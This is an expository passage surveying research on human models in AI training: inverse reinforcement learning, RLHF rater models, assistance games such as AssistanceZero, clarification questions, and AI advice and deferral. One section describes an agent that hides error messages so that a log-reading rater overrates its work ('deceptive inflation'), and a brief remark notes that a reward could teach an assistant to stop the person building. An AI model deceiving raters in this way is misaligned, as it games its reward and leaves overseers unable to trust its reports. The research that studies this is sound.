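3. Now prefer the simplest explanation, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. Some absurd explanations are among the simplest. In one, the person wants nothing and acts this way regardless. In another, the person is perfectly rational and wants exactly the actions they take.
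4. Take the sensible explanation and reverse both parts, so that the person wants the opposite and reliably picks the worst option. This predicts the same behaviour, and the two minus signs add almost nothing to the program.

The sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones because it has to describe human biases in detail. For instance, it would have to account for why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is longer but don't prove it.

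They conclude that inferring goals requires normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as rational. Observation alone can't supply these. People often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, so they must share some normative assumptions. Boltzmann rationality is another such assumption. Its positive β means that people lean towards what they value, which rules out the person who always picks the worst option. But it also treats any consistent liking for flattery as a goal, so a developer who considers that liking a bias has to base that judgement on something else.

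### When the human model is slightly wrong

If no human model is exactly right, it matters how much a small error costs. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate have studied this for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from a series of actions, such as a driver's turns. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, write f for the assumed human model and g for the true one. Each turns a reward function into behaviour. A person with true rewards R* behaves according to g(R*), and the algorithm looks for rewards R that would explain this behaviour under f:

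f(R) = g(R*)

The assumed model is robust to the mismatch if R is always close to R*. Comparing their values directly would be misleading, because doubling every reward changes the values but not what the person should do. Skalse and Abate therefore use a distance that is zero exactly when both reward functions rank all ways of behaving in the same order.

Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), found that the assumption of Boltzmann rationality is robust to many kinds of misspecification, while the assumption that people always act optimally is robust to none. The later analysis also measures the size of the errors in the inferred rewards, and finds that very mild misspecification can make them very large.

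The choice formula helps explain how this can happen. If 51 percent of raters choose A, the formula puts A ahead by 0.04. A bias that switches two raters in a hundred from A to B puts B ahead. Small changes in the split also have a large effect when raters nearly all agree. Agreement of 99 percent implies a gap of 4.6, and 99.9 percent implies 6.9. Reversing two nearly equal answers does little harm, so the theorem doesn't mean that every small error is serious. But a developer who knows only that the human model is roughly right can't assume that the rewards are too.

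The model can also be wrong when every rater is consistent. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Dong and colleagues use the same pattern of majorities to show that no single set of scores can fit all three comparisons. Under the formula, A's score would have to be 0.69 above B's, B's 0.69 above C's, and C's 0.69 above A's, but the gaps around a loop must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three answers the same score, even though no rater ranks them equally.

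Giving the reward model more detailed features doesn't solve this, and can make it worse. With cruder features, the model may treat two of the answers as the same and never register the conflict. In experiments on synthetic data and three real preference datasets, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total error at an intermediate level of detail. (This concerns how the model represents answers, not how it represents raters.)

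### Raters who see only part of the work

Raters may also judge work they can't fully see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI agent that installs software while the rater sees only a log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. Lang and colleagues keep the Boltzmann formula but replace each reward with its expected value over everything the rater thinks might have happened.

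Suppose a failed installation with a visible error is worth −5, skipping the installation is worth 0, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −6. A rater who finds no message in the log thinks it equally likely that the agent skipped the step or hid a failure, and so values the log at −3, which is better than the −5 for a visible error. Standard RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything, so it learns that hiding the error is better than showing it. Hiding the error gets a better rating unless the rater thinks the chance of a hidden failure is at least five in six.

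Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a system scores better by making raters overestimate its work. The opposite failure, overjustification, happens when raters are too suspicious. If a successful installation normally leaves no message, a rater may assume that the agent skipped it. The agent then learns to prove that it did the work by producing long logs, which the rater would prefer not to read. Lang and colleagues study a setting where what the rater sees follows directly from what happened. They prove that if standard RLHF prefers a worse policy to the best one in this setting, the worse policy must show at least one of these two failures.

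The proposed fix is to include the rater's beliefs in the formula. Lang and colleagues tested this in four small simulations where they knew the rater's beliefs exactly. Standard RLHF missed the best policy in all four, and the belief-aware version found it in three. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the ratings didn't contain enough information to identify the right rewards.

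Even if we know the rater's beliefs exactly, the ratings may not determine what the rater values. Suppose a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent used the command that hides errors, and the rater thinks the two cases equally likely. We can then infer only the average value of the two cases from the ratings. Both could be worth 5, or success with the command could be worth 25 and success without it −15. A system that learned the second set of values would use the command every time.

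Lang and colleagues prove that when the ratings determine the rewards, small errors in modelling the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. This is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's result, but it assumes that the rest of the model of the human is correct.

Nobody can list everything a rater might believe about a log of several thousand lines. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) therefore represents a belief by how strongly the rater thinks the work has certain features, such as speed and reliability for a computer program. The paper is theoretical, and it acknowledges that researchers can't model beliefs precisely because they don't have a full list of the features people use.

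### Lowering β where bias is likely

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) keep the standard formula but give each comparison its own β. They illustrate cognitive bias with a well-known puzzle about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people say Linda is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

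In their method, a language model acts as a judge and estimates D, the probability that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. A second formula turns this into β:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

The threshold θ sets how much suspicion is needed to lower β substantially, and k sets how sharply β falls. For example, with θ at 0.5 and k at 10, β is 0.98 when D is 0.1 and 0.02 when D is 0.9. The judge assesses the rater's chosen answer as well as the question, so a rater who avoids the Linda trap keeps nearly full weight.

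The main test used CogBias, a collection of about 30,000 test cases designed to trigger cognitive biases. For each question, Horter and colleagues paired the least biased answer, which they treated as correct, with the most biased one. They simulated raters who often preferred the biased answer, trained a reward model on those choices, and used it to train a language model. The table shows how often the language model gave the correct answer on 2,900 new questions. Before this training, it answered 42.4 percent correctly.

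| Biased choices per correct choice | β fixed at 1 | β varied by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With a fixed β, the result at three to one is far below the 25 percent of choices that were correct. This is probably because the reward model scores the majority's answer higher, and training then pushes the language model to give that answer almost every time. Other fixed values of β and random values did no better.

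Varying β lets a minority of correct choices outweigh a majority of biased ones. With three biased choices for every correct one, the formula scores the correct answer higher only if the correct choice's β is more than three times that of each biased choice. With five, it must be more than five times. If every rater made the biased choice, lowering β couldn't recover the right answer, because there would be no correct choices to favour.

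The method also needs a judge that recognises the bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias where the judge was right more than 85 percent of the time, but by 1 point at most for the four where it was close to guessing. The researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct judges whose answers were consistently reversed, and further labelled data to choose k and θ.

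These labels supply a normative assumption that can't be inferred from the raters' choices. In the Linda problem, the assumption comes from probability theory and few people would object to it, but for flattery or political loyalty, someone would have to decide what counts as a bias. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model discount people's stated preferences risks paternalism.

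### Learning from people who are still learning

Most methods for inferring goals assume that the way a person chooses stays the same. But someone new to a streaming service may try several genres before discovering that they like thrillers best. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer from choices made during that process. What the observer can infer depends on how the person learns.

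They first consider a no-regret learner, whose average loss per choice, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero. An observer can do nearly as well as the learner by assuming that the learner's latest choice is the best one. With rewards between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is at most 1 more than the upper bound on the learner's.

But the observer can't learn how much the person values the other options. Someone who watches only thrillers may dislike everything else or may like all genres equally. Either way, they count as a no-regret learner and make the same choices.

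The second kind of learner follows the Boltzmann formula, using estimates of the rewards that become more accurate over time. This person's less favoured choices also help show how the rewards compare. Suppose they choose thrillers 60 percent of the time, comedies 30 percent and documentaries 10 percent. With β at 1, the estimated reward for thrillers is about 0.69 higher than for comedies, the logarithm of 60/30, and the estimated reward for comedies is about 1.10 higher than for documentaries, the logarithm of 30/10.

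The observer can count all the choices, including the early ones, because early mistakes matter less as the record grows. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the learner's estimates improve fast enough, collecting a hundred times as many choices cuts the observer's average error to roughly a tenth.

This result assumes that the observer knows β, that the person's estimates converge on the truth, and that no option becomes too rare. The researchers offer proofs but no experiments, and they leave some stronger guarantees as conjectures. They also note that Boltzmann rationality doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning. For example, the owner of the smart pantry may know that they eat too many Doritos and still never eat fewer. A longer record of their eating would not help the observer infer their goal.

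### Have richer human models done better?

In simulations by Horter's group and Lang's group, a richer model usually outperformed the standard one. But both groups simulated the raters, so they knew what the raters really wanted and what had distorted their choices.

Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reviews attempts to account for known features of human choice, such as attitudes to risk and the tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. Chan and colleagues found that a wrong model of human behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred rewards, and that a more accurate model reduces them. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the model from data instead of specifying it, but ran into significant practical difficulties.

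A richer model of real raters could predict their choices better and still be wrong about their goals, because many combinations of goal and bias can produce the same choices. Testing whether the model has the goals right requires separate evidence of what people want. That evidence is easy to find when a question has an agreed correct answer, as in the Linda puzzle, but developers can then often train on the answer directly and may not need raters at all. Richer models would be most useful for questions without an agreed answer, where they are also hardest to check.

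Better data may therefore help more than a better formula. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many ratings that are easy to collect with a few that are harder to collect, from raters who see everything the system did. Raters could also question the system about the parts they can't see, although this requires a way to get reliable answers. A system can also track several possible goals and act cautiously until it learns more.

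Morewedge and colleagues recommend collecting behavioural data over longer periods and running experiments that interrupt people's habits. In one such experiment, researchers paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Afterwards, the users spent 22 percent less time on Facebook than before and reported greater well-being, which suggests that part of their earlier use had been habit.

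## Assistants that plan while unsure of the user's goal

In an assistance game, the system keeps a probability for each goal the person might have and updates these probabilities while the two work together. RLHF instead treats the reward function learned from people's ratings as if it were correct.

### The parts of the game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the game for two players, a person and an assistant. It has these parts:

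- **States** describe the world, such as which blocks stand where.
- **Two sets of actions**, one for each player, change the state.
- **A goal parameter**, θ, encodes what the person wants. Only the person sees it.
- **A prior** gives the probability of each goal at the start.
- **A shared reward** depends on the state, both players' actions and θ. Both players get the same score.

The assistant has to maximise a score without being given the person's goal, θ, so learning about θ from what the person does can raise its score. It gains nothing by hiding an error message from a rater, because the score depends on what happened, not on what the rater saw. Nobody can compute this score for a real user, so developers have to train the assistant with simulated people whose goals they have chosen.

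The person has a reason to teach the assistant. In an example from the paper, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and then the assistant makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. A person working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. If the person does this, an assistant that assumes they are acting as if alone, and that initially considered every θ equally likely, concludes that θ is somewhere between 0.5 and 1. It then makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, they give up 0.04, but the assistant then makes 50 of each, worth 50. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning leaves out this kind of teaching because it assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them.

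Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an assistant can play optimally by tracking only the current state and the probability it assigns to each possible goal. Exact solutions still take a great deal of computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the person is rational, but researchers could still solve only small problems.

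### Acting, asking or waiting

Suppose a person is building a house and wants either a sloped roof or a flat one. They place a block that 80 percent of people who want a sloped roof would place at this point, but only 20 percent of people who want a flat one. The assistant multiplies each goal's probability by the probability of the action under that goal, then divides by the total:

| Goal | Probability before | Probability of the action | Product | Probability after |
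|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sloped roof | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Flat roof | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Suppose the right roof is worth 10 points and the wrong one −10. If the probability that the person wants a sloped roof is 0.8, building one now is worth 6 points on average. Asking first guarantees the right roof, so if the interruption subtracts 1 point, asking is worth 9 and the assistant should ask. If the probability were 0.97, building a sloped roof without asking would be worth 9.4 on average, so the assistant should build it.

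The assistant could also wait for another equally informative action, which would either raise the probability of a sloped roof to 0.94 or return it to 0.5. A flat roof would not be the better choice in either case, so the average stays at 6. Waiting therefore gains nothing, because information is valuable only if it could change the decision. Before the first action, waiting was worth 6 because the assistant had no idea which roof to build.

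*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adds the option of acting first and letting the person correct the result. If a correction lowers the value by 2 and always leads to the right roof, building now is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6, more than asking is worth.

### Learning to cook with people

The 80 and 20 percent in the roof example come from a human model, and if they are wrong, so are the assistant's conclusions. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) showed how much the human model matters even when both players know the goal. They used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it.

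Many game-playing programs learn by self-play, practising with copies of themselves. This works well in competitive games such as Go, where an opponent's mistake only helps the program. In a cooperative game, a partner's mistake hurts both players, especially if the program didn't expect it.

The researchers compared training alongside a model of human play with self-play and with a variant of self-play that trains a population of programs. They recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens. They used half of the recordings to train the human model, which simply imitated what people did, and the other half to train a second model for testing.

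The self-play programs scored very well with copies of themselves and much worse with the test model. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they tended to act as if everyone would walk in the same direction, and kept colliding with human partners until the person gave way. Training with the human model produced a more flexible partner. In a study with 60 people, this partner scored best in three kitchens and roughly matched the best alternative in the other two. The advantage was smaller than in simulation, possibly because real people learned to work around the self-play programs' habits.

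Carroll and colleagues also tried a planner that computed nearly the best response to its partner. It did well with an exact model of the partner, but with the model learned from the other half of the recordings, it got stuck in loops and could do much worse. So planning more carefully can make an error in the human model do more harm.

Training with the human model may have helped only because it exposed the program to more varied situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, but a later result gives it some support. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained a program with partners that followed many different conventions. In the ring-shaped kitchen, 25 people scored higher with this program than the average score with an expert human partner.

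Training partners with different habits may still all want the same thing. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a program trained with varied partners who all made onion soup. When a person tried to make tomato soup, the program added onions and ruined it. The paper proposes training with partners who have their own preferences.

### AssistanceZero

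In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft. Only the person sees the blueprint. Placing or removing a block correctly earns 1 point, and doing so incorrectly loses 1. There are more than 10^400 possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that learns by trial and error without planning ahead. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even the best of many variants built only 7 percent of the house. That variant rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, and they warn that this reward could teach an assistant to stop the person from building.

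AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, a method that reached superhuman play in chess and Go. A neural network reads the history of the game and produces four outputs, called heads:

- probabilities for the assistant's next action
- an estimate of the total reward still to come
- probabilities for the type of block at each position in the finished house
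- probabilities for the person's next action

AlphaZero needs only the first two, because the rules of chess determine what each move does and who wins. An assistant also has to predict the person's response and the reward. It does this in a tree search, which tries out many possible futures:

1. Choose an assistant action that has done well in the search so far or that the search has rarely tried.
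2. Draw a human action from the predicted probabilities.
3. Work out the new state and estimate the reward by averaging over possible goals. For example, if a position has a 70 percent chance of needing a brick, placing one there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.
4. Continue until the search reaches a new situation, estimate its value, and use that to update the values of the actions that led there.

The assistant favours the actions that the search selected most often. Training then adjusts the first head to match the search's selections, and the other three to match what happened in the game. With the same simulated person as in the PPO tests, AssistanceZero built 27 percent of the house. After training, it did equally well without the search, so the advantage didn't come from extra computation during play.

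Laidlaw and colleagues also compared AssistanceZero with two assistants modelled on how developers train language models. The pretrained assistant learned to predict a builder's next action and acted when it was confident, much like code autocompletion. The fine-tuned assistant then learned to imitate a human expert helping someone build. This comparison used a better human model than the PPO tests:

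| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the simulated person placed or removed | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The fine-tuned assistant had only nine recorded games to imitate, so its poor result is weak evidence of how well imitation would work with more data. The researchers didn't test full RLHF, partly because raters would struggle to judge single actions such as a step to the left.

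Sixteen people then built a house under four conditions, in varying order: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the fine-tuned assistant's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were particularly impressed by how it handled corrections, as it often removed the remaining wrong blocks after someone removed one or two.

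### Which simulated person to train with

The assistant learned what people's actions mean from simulated people, so Laidlaw and colleagues tested eight models of human behaviour. The table compares four of them with real people. The prediction error is the −log p loss from the X-ray example, averaged over the real people's actions.

| Human model | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes |
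|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Maximises reward (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitates people | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitates people and plans ahead | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward-maximising models built much faster than people and were poor at predicting what people would do. Assistants trained with them did worst when paired with the other human models. Pure imitation predicted single actions best, but its small errors added up and it built too slowly. Combining imitation with planning came closest to people's overall pace and generally produced the best assistants.

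Even this model learned from just 18 games by five people, four of whom had played Minecraft before. It was good enough for a task where people place blocks according to a visible blueprint. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test situations where people may not know exactly what they want, such as asking for help with an essay.

### When one action reveals the goal

As the paperclip example shows, people may choose actions partly for what they reveal. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) studied assistance games in which the person acts informatively and the assistant interprets the actions with that in mind. Working out both strategies usually takes too much computation to do while the assistant is in use. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of games where a single round of reasoning is enough.

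In their example, a person and an assistant have partly built one of two shapes. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person places a block, and then the assistant places the last one. People who want A always start at the side. For B the order doesn't matter, so people who ignore the assistant start at the side half the time. If A has probability b beforehand, a side block raises it to

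2b / (1 + b)

If b is 0.2, the new probability is only 0.33, so the assistant puts its block on top and completes B. If the person starts on top, the assistant is certain the person wants B and completes it. Someone who wants A therefore can't get it, and this holds whenever b is below one third. Lazarski and Fisac call such an assistant incorrigible, because nothing the person does can change the outcome.

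A person who wants B and expects the assistant to reason this way will prefer to start with a block on top, because this removes all doubt. An assistant that knows this can conclude that a block on the side means the person wants A, however unlikely A seemed before, so the person can now get either shape.

Lazarski and Fisac prove that one such round gives an optimal solution under these conditions:

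- Each goal has its own signals, and no best action for one goal is also a best action for another.
- Signalling costs nothing, so the pair can do as well as if the assistant had known the goal. The paperclip example fails this condition, because the signal costs 0.04.
- Both players are rational, in the limit where they always choose the best option.

Real people might not follow the signalling rule. Suppose b is 0.2 and people keep acting as if they were alone. The first assistant is then wrong for everyone who wants A, or 20 percent of the time. The second is wrong for everyone who wants B and starts at the side. That is half of the people who want B, so it is wrong 40 percent of the time. Lazarski and Fisac would reply that the second assistant still gives people more control, since anyone who learns the rule can get either shape. The paper has no study with real people, so it doesn't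 show how quickly they would learn the rule.

### Helping without inferring the goal

Inferring a person's goal is difficult when there are many possible goals or when the assistant's list leaves out the right one. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposes an assistant that increases a person's ability to control their surroundings without inferring their goal. The paper measures this ability by empowerment, which is how much information a person's actions carry about what happens next. Empowerment is zero if all actions lead to the same result, and 2 bits if four equally likely actions lead to four different results.

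*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) made empowerment easier to estimate in complex settings but did not test the method on real people. According to the paper, empowerment can also conflict with a person's goal if pursuing that goal closes off other options. For example, an assistant might keep a doorway open when the person wants to brick it up.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a language model that suggests code. When the next piece of code is easy to predict, typing it gives the programmer little influence, so the assistant should write it and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. To find that point, a language model estimates the probability of each successive piece of text. If the next three pieces have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the combined probability falls from 0.9 to 0.81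 and then 0.24. With a cut-off of 0.8, the assistant learns to write the first two pieces and leave the third to the programmer.

In a study with 18 programmers, 78 percent said they would enjoy using this assistant more than an ordinary one limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per suggestion. The programmers accepted 8.1 percent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 percent of the ordinary assistant's. However, it made only about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333, so people accepted fewer in total, roughly 17 instead of 21. The study shows that programmers liked an assistant that interrupted less and stopped sooner. It didn't measure whether they could achieve a wider range of things, and it covered only competition-style problems.

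Giving one person more control can take it away from someone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulated an assistant that moves boxes around a small grid to help a user while a bystander pursues a different goal. The bystander counted as disempowered if they had less control than with an assistant that acted at random. Depending on what the assistant could do, the bystander was disempowered in 27 to 56 percent of layouts when the assistant maximised the user's empowerment, and in 49 to 96 percent when it inferred the user's goal.

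The 96 percent came from assistants that could also freeze the bystander for a few steps. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment objective already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it gave the assistant less reason to freeze them. Maximising the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment reduced the harm to bystanders but significantly lowered the user's reward. Neither inferring the user's goal nor empowering the user protects other people unless the objective includes them.

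### Language models that ask

Laidlaw and colleagues outlined, as future work, how developers could train a general-purpose language model in an assistance game. The actions would be messages, and the goals would be written task descriptions. One language model would play the user and another would judge the result. Since then, researchers have mostly applied one part of the game to language models, deciding when to ask a question.

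Nguyen-Hien's group built an assistant that handles uncertainty about the user's goal without further training. It prompts a language model to list possible intentions, weigh them against the conversation and simulate the user's answers. It then asks a question only if the expected benefit outweighs the drawback of asking. In a test of household planning, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of simulated users' preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model trained to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions.

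In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues trained a small language model to ask better questions about images that people want to create. They removed details from full descriptions and rewarded the model for recovering them from a simulated user. In a study with 76 people and 456 sessions, the trained model helped people match a reference image more closely, with fewer questions and in less time. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trains a single model to adjust how it handles uncertainty according to numerical penalties given in the prompt.

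Without such methods, language models don't reliably ask for clarification when they should. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026) told three vision-language models to request clarification whenever they were unsure which object a description referred to. Even in this simple task, the models often failed to turn their uncertainty into a suitable question. More reasoning may not help, since Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models generally asked for less clarification as their reasoning effort increased.

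## Training models to advise people and to hand cases over to them

The main difficulty in an assistance game is working out what the person wants. In many jobs, the goal is already clear. The hospital, the radiologist and the software company all want to find pneumonia, for example, and the uncertainty is about what the radiologist will do with the system's output. Developers can account for that response in training in two ways. They can train a model to give advice that helps a person make good final decisions, or train it to answer some cases alone and pass the rest to a person, which researchers call deferral.

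### The most accurate model and the best teammate

*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) studies a simple form of advice. The model gives an answer and a confidence level, and the user either accepts the answer or ignores it and solves the case unaided. The model's accuracy therefore matters only in the cases where the user accepts its answer, called the accept region.

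Suppose a user is right 80 percent of the time and accepts a model's advice only when its confidence is at least 95 percent. Model A has 90 percent confidence in its answer to each of 100 cases, and gets 90 of them right. The user never accepts its advice, so the team gets 80 right. Model B has 98 percent confidence in 60 cases and 65 percent in the other 40, and its accuracy in each group roughly matches its confidence. Alone, it gets about 85 right. But the user accepts its advice on the 60 cases and answers the other 40 without it, so the team gets 58.8 + 32, or about 91, right.

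Bansal and colleagues turned this idea into a training objective by giving each outcome a value, which they call team utility:

| | Right decision | Wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| User accepts the advice | 1 | −β |
| User solves the case | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

Here β is the penalty for a mistake and λ is the cost of the user's effort, both measured against the value of one right decision. If the model's confidence is p and the user's own accuracy is a, accepting is worth p − (1 − p)β on average and solving is worth a − (1 − a)β − λ. A rational user who takes the confidence at face value accepts when

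p ≥ a − λ/(1 + β)

This threshold is never higher than the user's own accuracy, so the user in the example is too cautious. Someone who is right 80 percent of the time should accept advice at 80 percent confidence, or lower if solving cases takes effort. The better teammate depends on the threshold:

| User's threshold | Team with A | Team with B |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (too cautious) | 80% | 91% |
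| 80% (rational, effort costs nothing) | 90% | 91% |
| 55% (rational, λ = 0.5 and β = 1) | 90% | 85% |

Most of B's lead came from the user's excessive caution. A is better for a user who finds the work burdensome, so developers can't choose between the two models until they know which threshold real users apply.

Training on team utility was also difficult. When the model's confidence is below the threshold, the result depends only on the user, so a small change to the model does not affect it. An untrained model has low confidence in almost all its predictions, so training had no gradient to follow. This is an extreme version of the weak learning signal that Autor and colleagues later found with cost weights. Bansal and colleagues avoided the problem by starting from a model already trained for accuracy.

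The table shows how further training on team utility changed simple linear models on four real datasets. The simulated user was always right, λ was 0.5 and β was 1. Expected utility uses the probability the model assigned to the true answer, while realised utility counts only whether each decision was right.

| Task | Accuracy before | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in expected utility | Change in realised utility |
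|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 88.1% | −0.4 | +0.066 | −0.035 |
| German credit data | 75.4% | −1.5 | 0 | −0.019 |
| FICO credit data | 72.9% | −24.7 | +0.013 | −0.075 |
| Reoffending | 66.9% | −17.0 | +0.015 | −0.020 |

Expected utility rose on three of the four tasks, but realised utility fell on all of them. The two can diverge partly because a model raises its expected utility by becoming more confident in correct advice that the user would have accepted anyway. The researchers then searched exhaustively through linear models with only two features, directly for high realised utility. The best gain on a real task was 0.007 on new data, compared with about 0.07 on an artificial dataset designed to illustrate the effect.

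On the FICO data, a user who solved every case alone would score 0.5, but advice from the most accurate model lowered the team's score to 0.487. Training on team utility helped in a different way here. It produced a model that was 25 points less accurate but unsure about every case, so the user ignored it and did better alone. The gains were generally larger for less accurate users. On hospital deaths, expected utility rose by 0.127 with a user who was right 80 percent of the time, about twice the gain with a perfect user.

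All of these users followed the formula, and no people took part. The study gives good reasons to think accuracy is the wrong target, but it doesn't provide a reliable way to train for the right one.

### Weighting cases by the chance of acceptance

Real people accept and reject advice in less orderly ways. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, estimate how likely a particular person is to accept advice that contradicts their first judgement. If that probability is p for a given case, the expected loss is

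p × loss(advice, y) + (1 − p) × loss(own judgement, y)

The second term is the same whichever model gives the advice, so training can ignore it and weight each case by p. Correcting ten mistakes prevents nine of them if the doctor would give up each mistake nine times out of ten, but only one if the doctor would defend each mistake nine times out of ten.

The TeamRules method starts with records of the person's decisions, their confidence in each one, and their responses to contradictory advice. Earlier research found that people who are confident in their own answer are less likely to accept such advice. A separate model uses these records to estimate p. TeamRules then builds a set of if–then rules and gives advice only when a rule covers the case and p is at least 0.5. It also adds a fixed penalty for every contradiction, because considering one takes time. If that penalty is as large as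 the loss from a mistake, the best policy is to give no advice.

Wolczynski and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of simulated people. Rational people accept advice only where their own judgement is weak, irrational people accept it only where their judgement is strong, and neutral people are rational most of the time. The table shows the share of wrong decisions on the FICO data when contradictions carry no penalty.

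| Simulated person | Alone | With rules trained for accuracy | With TeamRules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 22.9% | 10.0% | 11.1% |
| Neutral | 22.9% | 24.1% | 21.1% |
| Irrational | 22.0% | 41.2% | 22.0% |

Ordinary training for accuracy worked slightly better than TeamRules for the rational person. For the other two, it made the team perform worse than the person alone. TeamRules gave the irrational person no advice, because they were already right in every case where they would accept it.

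These results assume that the system knows p exactly, although the researchers report that the method kept its advantage with imperfect estimates. A larger concern is that the method treats p as fixed, when people's willingness to accept advice may change with the advice they get. And if a system stops contradicting people wherever they resist, it will never correct their most confident mistakes.

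### Learning what to show people

So far the advice has always been an answer, with or without a confidence level. In *Beyond End Predictions*, a short workshop paper from 2022, Buçinca, Chouldechova and colleagues argue that decision tools offer predictions mainly because machine learning produces them conveniently. They would rather give people relevant information about the case, since people tend to follow wrong predictions even when these come with an explanation.

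An earlier project had already tried to learn what to show. Hilgard, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans*, trained a neural network to turn each case into a display, such as a scatterplot, that leads people to good decisions. Training normally works backwards from the final error to find out how each part of the system should change, but nobody can calculate how a small change in a picture will alter a person's decision. The researchers therefore trained a second network as a stand-in for the person:

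1. Show people the current displays and record their decisions.
2. Train the stand-in to predict those decisions.
3. Adjust the displays so that the stand-in makes fewer mistakes.
4. Repeat with the new displays, because the stand-in may be inaccurate for displays unlike the ones people have seen.

The stand-in only has to indicate which changes to the current display would help, so it doesn't have to be a good model of human judgement in general.

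In the first experiment, 12 computer science students looked at clouds of 40 points in three dimensions. From the right angle, each cloud formed an X or an O. The system had to find a flat view that made the shape visible. The students' average accuracy rose from 68 percent in the first round to 91 percent in the fifth, when three quarters of them made no mistakes. The students never received feedback on their answers, so they couldn't have learned from their errors. Some of the early views were useless to people even though a computer could classify every cloud from them.

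The second experiment used real loan records and about 6,000 decisions by online workers. The display was a computer-generated face, presented as an assistant, whose expression changed with the loan application. Workers who saw only the application were right 57.5 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for those who also saw the face after six rounds of training. But showing workers the model's predicted probability worked about as well, and the model alone was right 73 percent of the time. The face seemed to keep people more involved. Of the workers who saw it, 83 percent said they had used the loan data at least as much as the advice, compared with 47 percent of those who saw the probability.

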